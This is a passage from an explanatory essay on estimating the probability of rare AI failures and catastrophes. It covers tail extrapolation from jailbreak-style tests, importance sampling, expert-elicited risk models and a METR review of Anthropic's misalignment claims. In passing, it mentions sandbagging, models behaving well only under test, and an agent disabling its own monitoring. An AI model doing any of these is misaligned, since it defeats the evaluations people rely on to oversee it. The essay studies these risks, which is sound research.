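The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

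Here is an invented example with 1,000 test prompts.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured values are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds, so the next two exponents are about −2.67 and −1.78. A developer who saw only the 1,000 tests would probably have recorded no failures.

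Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, testing two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

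The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these large misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. A developer who wants to rule out rare disasters needs forecasts that are accurate at such low probabilities.

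Jones and colleagues' largest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. They suggest that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. I think this is optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

### When the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt

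The method assumes that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give this example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They also applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested.

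They traced the error to three sources. Random noise in the sample tends to push the forecast up. If the true curve bends, the forecast can err in either direction. If the sample is missing a rare kind of prompt, that always pulls the forecast down. A better way of fitting the line would not fix this last error if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures fall where the line predicts. In one experiment, they gave a model a password and told it never to reveal it. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leak far less likely. But training can also make a model more predictable by making it fail consistently. An earlier attempt without safeguards improved the forecast but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

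This approach requires developers to already have examples of the rare prompts to train on. In the password game, the researchers produced these attack prompts themselves.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Other researchers estimate a rare failure's probability by looking for it deliberately. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the problem using very small models of one to four layers. They fed each model eight kinds of random text and measured how often a particular word or word fragment was its top choice. They ran each model more than four billion times per kind of text to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that few runs, ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero, whether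 the true probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Their better methods used importance sampling. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase, and the model fails on half of those inputs. An analyst who puts the phrase into half of 1,000 tests should see about 250 failures. Each counts for only 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, because the phrase appeared 500,000 times as often as it naturally would. The estimate is

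250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

which is correct. The analyst has to know about the phrase or find it by a search, though. If the search misses some other cause of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the result will show it.

Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model will produce an unwanted word without searching for an input that triggers it. The analyst runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real samples then give over four billion artificial ones, and the analyst counts how many would produce the unwanted word. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did better in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton give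 a case where it must fail. If a model scrambles its input with a secure code, finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, even though estimating the chance of that output is easy.

Later work partly changed that ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest words, and activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. Their own method breaks a very rare event into a chain of more likely steps, just as a one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine successive one-in-ten events. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from word to word. When Parulekar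 and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation performed best because it tends to overestimate. For catastrophic risks, I would accept some overestimation to reduce the chance of underestimating them.

### From single words to whole answers

People worry more about harmful answers and actions than about single words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

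Their results also show that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will answer the same question safely again. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions when it always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 random attempts per question, it had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. Wording mattered even more, so a precise estimate for one prompt can be nearly useless for a reworded version of it. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of answering harmfully. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the probability was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher.

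Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used methods from physics to study how often a small model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They describe the field as in its infancy, and the newest results support this. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model several times while it writes. At each pause, they copy the partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the total probability the same. For one story prompt, their best versions needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. The average over 40 runs was close to the true value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but the typical spread between runs was larger than that value, at about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

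A more ambitious approach would calculate the probability from the network's structure without running any samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates this for simple networks with random, untrained weights. If it worked for trained models, analysts would no longer need to find a failing input first, but extending it from random weights to a trained language model would be a very large step.

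### Each method needs a definition of failure

All of these methods need a rule that gives each output a yes or no, or at least a score with a cut-off. The rule is trivial when the target is a single word. For harmful answers, Angell and colleagues use another language model as a judge, and they warn that judges make mistakes and might miss harm produced by a capable misaligned system. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an estimate of one in a million would reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior.

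The rule can be fairly broad. Wu and Hilton note that "the model writes buggy code" becomes a formal definition if another model checks the code for bugs. For models that behave well only in tests, they suggest that an analyst could describe a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet after release, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across that range. The analyst would still need a definition of catastrophic behaviour, and it would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

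A definition such as "more than 50 deaths" does not work as a rule of this kind, because the deaths occur outside the agent's output, possibly months later. The analyst has to substitute something that appears in the output, such as instructions for making a poison or a command that disables an alarm. Each substitute comes from a harm that someone has already imagined, so the resulting probability is for a rare but known failure and does not cover failures that no one has listed.

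Liu and colleagues' method can help when the list of harms changes. It always samples from the original model, so analysts can keep the weighted answers and apply a new definition later. In one test, they widened the definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples. With the widest definition, their estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from two importance-sampling methods tuned to the old definition were about 60% too low. An analyst who learns of a new kind of harm could check the saved answers for it, provided that the harm is visible in them.

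The same methods could also estimate how often an agent takes a recognisable first step, such as switching off its own monitoring, that could lead to many different harms. Angell and colleagues sketch how to extend their method to longer exchanges by simulating the user, but their experiments cover only single questions. Even a good estimate of how often the first step occurs would not give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on the probability of every later step.

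## Estimates built from causal models and expert judgement

Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by splitting a scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. They can also ask experts for the overall probability directly. Both approaches give estimates for events that have never happened, and both depend heavily on judgement.

### From a chain of steps to a yearly figure

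The usual formula for harm that people cause deliberately is

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built a six-step method around it:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent the risk.
2. Break each scenario into the parts of the formula, and break the chance of success into the steps that an attempt must pass.
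3. Estimate every part for a world in which attackers make no real use of AI, from crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Pick a measurable indicator for each part. So far these have all been benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
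6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The method lets analysts look up a new AI model's estimated risk from its benchmark scores without questioning the experts again. But no data connect benchmark scores with crime, so the connection comes entirely from expert opinion.

To check whether its reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check tested only one person, on a subject with plenty of past cases.

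For the fifth step, the experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again. Each answer has four parts: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. Software fits a curve to these values. For quantities such as money, the mean of the curve is

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where a and b are its two ends and m is its peak. If the curve for the damage from one attack runs from $10,000 to $2 million and peaks at $100,000, the mean is about $400,000. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore give a total that is far too low.

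A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for each part, multiplies them and repeats this many times. Each draw uses the curves of a single expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss.

The estimate by Murray and colleagues does not show how bad an unusually bad year could be. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. Because catastrophes are events of this kind, the current method is better suited to frequent crimes.

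### What nine models of AI-assisted crime found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, applied the method to nine kinds of computer crime and espionage. In seven of them, it estimated higher yearly losses when attackers had the best AI systems of late 2025 than when they had none. The estimates rose significantly again for an imagined system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single part of the formula accounted for most of the extra harm.

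In the other two scenarios, extortion of large companies and spying by the most capable states, the estimated losses fell. One reason given was that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. The method also contributed, because the estimators sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the baseline had, which lowered the mean even when they expected little change.

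The models hold defences constant and assume that criminals can get around an AI company's safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The models also leave out unlisted routes to success. A modeller can represent these with a "leak" term, a small extra probability that an attempt succeeds in some other way, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the AI systems they rated are now more than a year old.

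Such estimates are difficult to check against reality. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the current cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic on the Delphi study's scale. But the interval is nine times as wide as that rise, so nobody could confirm the rise just by comparing totals this uncertain.

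*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to estimating the probability of a catastrophic event. It asked experts how likely it was that at least one worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help with such attacks was widely available. The sample was small, and the study describes the evidence as fragmentary.

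### Language models in place of experts

Human experts estimated only one of the nine crime scenarios, the extortion of small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten parts with five difficulty levels each, so a full set was 50 estimates per person, each with a range and reasons. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary by the team's organisation, SaferAI, one such exercise costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

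For the other eight scenarios, the team asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. It also had the model estimate the small-company scenario for comparison. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

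Five personas generated by one model share its faults, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Their estimates differed less than the humans' did. The model also sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which is illogical because the question stated that such a system could solve all the easier tasks too.

Human experts made similar mistakes. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was three times lower than the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer at every difficulty level. Since nobody knows the true values, comparing a model with human experts can show that it imitates them, but not that either is accurate.

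Language models have become much better at forecasting questions whose answers later become known. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points in spring 2025. But those questions were settled within months, which allows developers to find and correct a bot's errors. Developers get no such feedback on estimates of catastrophes. Also, when the danger is a misaligned AI model, an estimator built in the same way could share the fault it is supposed to assess.

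### Steps that fail together

Suppose the agent in the earlier grid example gives one faulty order a year to disconnect a healthy line. Four things must then go wrong: an operator approves the order, automatic protection fails to contain the overload, the restart takes a week, and more than 50 people die. An expert considers each step separately and gives each a probability of 10%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four happen is

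0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that one faulty order in ten comes during extreme heat. Operators are overworked, lines are near their limits, repairs are slow and homes are dangerously hot, so each step has an 82% chance of going wrong. On other days the chance is 2%. The average for each step is still 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%, exactly as the expert said. But the chance that all four happen is

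0.1 × 0.82⁴ + 0.9 × 0.02⁴ ≈ 0.045

or about once in 22 years, which is 450 times as often.

| Step | Probability if independent | Probability once the earlier steps have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves the order | 10% | 10% |
| Protection fails to contain the overload | 10% | 68% |
| The restart takes a week | 10% | 82% |
| More than 50 people die | 10% | 82% |
| All four | 0.01% | 4.5% |

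The last column shows the cause of the gap. Once an operator has approved a bad order, there is an 82% chance that the day is extremely hot, so the next step is much more likely to fail too. After two failures, extreme heat is almost certain. At $25 billion per blackout, the expected loss rises from $2.5 million a year to about $1.1 billion.

Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to assume that the previous step has already succeeded. If the experts do this, multiplying their answers is correct. The method still treats other parts as independent, including the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easy victims would presumably attract more attackers.

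Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper says that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Accounting for correlations is laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among the available tools. A copula is a mathematical function that makes quantities move together without changing the range of each one. SaferAI decided against copulas for now because experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates could cancel the benefit.

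Correlation can lower the total probability as well as raise it. If an attacker has two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19% if the routes are independent, but only 10% if they always succeed or fail together. Modellers who assume independence therefore cannot rely on their estimates being consistently too high or consistently too low.

### Drawing the common causes

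A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities under every combination of its causes. In the blackout example, "extreme heat" would have an arrow to each of the four steps. If tomorrow's forecast is for extreme heat, the analyst enters that in the network, and the chance that a faulty order leads to the full disaster becomes 0.82⁴, or 45%. On any other day it is about one in six million. The company could therefore remove nearly all the calculated risk by not letting the agent disconnect lines in extreme heat. An analyst who had only the four separate estimates of 10% would have had no reason to propose this.

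Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mostly to link the steps of one kind of attack. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want the network to represent the wider system, including defences. They aim to calculate the probability that a threat has crossed a limit at which a company or government should act, for example by pausing a release or ordering an audit. They demonstrate the approach on fraudulent emails and do not propose a particular limit.

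A wider network requires many more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, yet attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. For a scenario with a known common cause, the extra work seems worthwhile even if the numbers are rough, because the diagram's structure can matter more than the exact values.

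The diagram cannot include a common cause that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues describe one that modellers know about but mostly leave out. If AI systems score below their real ability, because the testers did not try hard enough or because a system did badly on purpose, the estimates based on those scores are all too low together. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once models include it.

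### The case for asking about the total instead

In the comments on SaferAI's post, a reader named Fabien argued that splitting the question into parts makes the answer worse. Experts who estimate total damage directly can allow for more criminals taking up a profitable attack, and for companies spending more on security as their losses mount. Multiplying fixed estimates of the parts leaves out both effects. The team had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien replied that if they agree on every part but not on the total, the modeller's formula is hiding the real disagreement.

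SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. It cited three older studies in which splitting the question gave better estimates, but conceded that their findings may not apply to AI and that combining the parts could undo the benefit of splitting. It plans to compare both methods.

That comparison would be valuable. Until someone makes it, a step-by-step model is most convincing when used to identify which safeguard to strengthen, which a single total cannot do. No one has shown that it estimates the total better than asking experts for it directly.

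### When the calculation is more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen

Very low calculated probabilities have a problem of their own. Suppose a careful report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this number is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then

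P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The result is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the authors refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

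A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists considered whether it could create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis relied on about 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

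The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument therefore does not have to mean a dangerous machine, but nobody knew before the correction that this flaw was harmless.

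*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the later collider at CERN, but no chain of human reasoning is nearly reliable enough to justify a figure that small.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as well as raise it. This is true when the calculated probability is 50%, but one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that Ord and colleagues' own argument could be wrong. They accept this and show that it changes little. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

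The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, and their figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. If it were one in a million instead, the total probability would be two in a billion. Analysts can therefore use the formula to see which judgement matters most, but they must still make that judgement themselves.

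In the blackout example, the term can be estimated. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that the four steps are independent and thinks that otherwise the heat model is right. The probability is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.045 ≈ 0.0024

or about 1 in 420 per year instead of 1 in 10,000. An analyst who reports the lower figure would be off by a factor of 24 because of a 5% doubt.

The best remedy for a possible flaw in a safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis for CERN used three arguments in this way. Safety arguments for AI agents are harder to make independent, because many of them assume that tests reveal what the agent can do.

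### What experts say when asked directly

Expert surveys about AI produce probabilities of several per cent or more, so the problem of tiny probabilities hardly affects them, but they have other weaknesses.

In the Delphi study described earlier, Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm in the five years to late 2030. Assuming companies and governments continue as they are, experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for the race between developers or states. Assuming practical countermeasures are in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

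The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, and the true probability could lie far outside it. A $100 billion loss also counts as "catastrophic", so 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, because they overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon falls under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, and 18 had a 10% chance each and the other six had 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. The panel's answers imply only that this chance is at least 21.5%.

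Estimates also depend on who gives them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts debated for months with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a disaster caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The two groups' estimates barely converged, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

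The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them study each other's reasons. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, while the sceptics' was about 0.1%. There is no neutral way to combine such estimates. The average of the two medians is about 10%, but their geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.4%.

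### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts about 2100, but some of its short-term questions have been settled. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts 8.6%.

Later forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

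The low estimates of extinction could still be right despite these misses. Fast progress makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, but the outcome also depends on whether people can control it, and the tournament's organisers found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The misses do count against any low estimate that relies on slow progress. They also weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on this subject, since superforecasters failed to foresee how fast AI would improve despite their strong general record.

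### A judgement of "low" without a number

AI companies usually have to make decisions about a model without any of these calculations. Anthropic stated that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

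METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or how well it had trained the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

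METR's most serious doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high, and that a company's methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is really low. If they would also reassure 60% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring report lowers the suspicion only to

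(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

If the methods would miss a high risk only 5% of the time, the same report would lower the probability of high risk to about 1%. A safety report should therefore include how often its methods would miss the problem. Developers can partly measure this by planting known faults in a model and checking whether the methods find them.

Readers also cannot compare "low" on its own with a limit such as 1 in 10,000 per year. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that would suit such cases. The assessor gives a range of probabilities instead of one number and rates the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Readers would have learned more from a wide range rated "weak" than from "low", and the range would have implied no more precision than the evidence allows.

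METR's reason for agreeing will also eventually stop applying. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the judgement has to be made again for every more capable model.

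## Assigning probability to harms nobody has thought of

Causal models and expert surveys mostly quantify dangers that somebody has already described. The total chance of a catastrophe also depends on dangers nobody has described, and an analyst who leaves them out in effect gives them a probability of zero.

### A row for "everything else"

Kaplan and Garrick added a row for "everything else", sₙ₊₁, which makes their list complete by definition. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it is useful because it turns an emotional complaint about the unknown into the question of how probable the extra row is, which evidence can help to answer.

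The row also needs a level of damage. No single figure could cover both a spoiled crate of drinks and a mass poisoning, so a narrower row, such as "everything else that kills more than 50 people", is easier to work with.

Kaplan and Garrick pointed to one piece of evidence that is always available. No scenario in the extra row has ever happened, because analysts would otherwise have given it a row of its own. They treated this as ordinary data and applied Bayes' theorem to it. Suppose an analyst expects such an event once in 1,000 years of operation, and spreads their belief over higher and lower rates along an exponential curve. After T years without one, the expected rate is

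1 ÷ (1,000 + T) per year

A thousand reactor-years without an event would halve the estimate, while two years of agents running businesses without one lowers it by 0.2%. The estimate for agents therefore depends almost entirely on the analyst's starting guess.

A count of zero unlisted accidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose reactors have had five unforeseen accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, each of a different kind, and engineers added each kind to the list after it happened. The row for "everything else" would still show zero, even after 50 such accidents, because engineers give each new kind its own row. A count of zero is informative only if the analyst fixed the list before starting to count. To learn from the past, analysts need to know how often accidents happened that were not on the list at the time.

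### Estimating the chance of a new kind of event

The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Sort n past events into kinds, and let f₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If a database holds 500 incidents and 40 kinds occurred once, the estimate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%.

This works because the last of the 500 records is the first of its kind only if no other record shares its kind, which is true of 40 of the 500. If the order of events carries no information, each record was equally likely to come last. The last record then had an 8% chance of being a new kind, and the next one should have about the same chance.

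The method also works with time in place of a count of events. If five kinds of reactor accident each occurred once in a record of 1,000 reactor-years, the estimated rate of accidents of kinds not yet seen is about five per 1,000 reactor-years. That is ten times the rate of 1 in 2,000 estimated from the count of zero. Engineers may already have imagined some of the kinds missing from the record, so the rate of accidents that would surprise them could be lower.

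How accurate is the 8%? *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62 ÷ n, whatever the source of the events. For 500 incidents, this means a typical error of no more than about 3.5 percentage points. An error guarantee is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the method to study facts that appear only once in training data, gives a bound on the error that holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

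error ≤ 1 ÷ n + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ γ) ÷ n)

With n = 500 and 95% confidence, the bound is 23 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 31%. The estimator's bias is at most 1 ÷ n, or 0.2 points, so less biased estimators, such as those sought in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), would help little here.

For catastrophes, relative error (the error as a proportion of the answer) matters more. An error of 3.5 percentage points is tolerable when the answer is 8%, but it is 350 times an answer of 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can be relied on to keep relative error small for every possible source of events, however large the sample. Analysts therefore have to assume something about how common the rare kinds of event are.

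### Good–Turing in software testing

Software testers have found a practical use for the Good–Turing estimate in fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the insect's species.

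In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for 12 hours. It tried 63.6 million inputs and found no crashes, but 447 paths had come up only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths among 124.8 million inputs, it was about eight in ten million. An undiscovered crash would count as a new path, so the same figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same rule for any round of testing that has exposed no errors.

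The rule of three gives a bound about 150 times lower from the same 12 hours. If the inputs are independent, 63.6 million without a crash give a 95% upper bound of about five in 100 million on the probability that an input causes a crash. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing. After 24 hours, the tester could expect to need another 1.3 million inputs to find one more path.

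Estimating how many kinds remain is harder than estimating their combined share. Böhme used a formula from ecology in which f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

number of unseen kinds ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

After 12 hours, this implied a total of about 6,370 paths, and after 24 hours, about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths after a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

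Böhme notes that the statistics cover only inputs that this fuzzer can generate, so they exclude crashes that need other inputs. The fuzzer also chooses new inputs partly based on what earlier ones found, so its samples are not independent. The forecast ten minutes into the test was that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the code five minutes later. It had actually covered 83.3%. Across six programs, though, the estimates became more accurate as testing went on.

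### Why incident records suit the method less well

A fuzzer assigns each input to a path automatically, but people have to decide what counts as a kind of AI incident. The estimate depends heavily on how finely they divide incidents into kinds. The counts below are invented, except for the 40 from the earlier example.

| How coders sort the 500 incidents | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new |
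|---|---|---|
| Seven broad areas of harm | 0 | 0% |
| Specific mechanisms of failure | 40 | 8% |
| Every combination of product, victim and mechanism | 450 | 90% |

*Whose Risks Count?* shows the same effect in real data. It checks whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before an incident of that type occurred. When risks were divided into 24 types, companies had never disclosed the relevant type, before or after the incident, for half of 1,901 incidents. That share fell to 42% with seven broad areas, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted. These figures measure disclosure, and a company may foresee a risk without disclosing it, but the records were the same each time, so the differences come from how the risks were grouped.

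That scheme could also reveal at most two new types, since 22 of its 24 already appear among the incidents. Good–Turing needs a list that coders can add to. Coders could reasonably set the level of detail by counting two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have stopped both. A new kind would then be one that existing safeguards probably miss.

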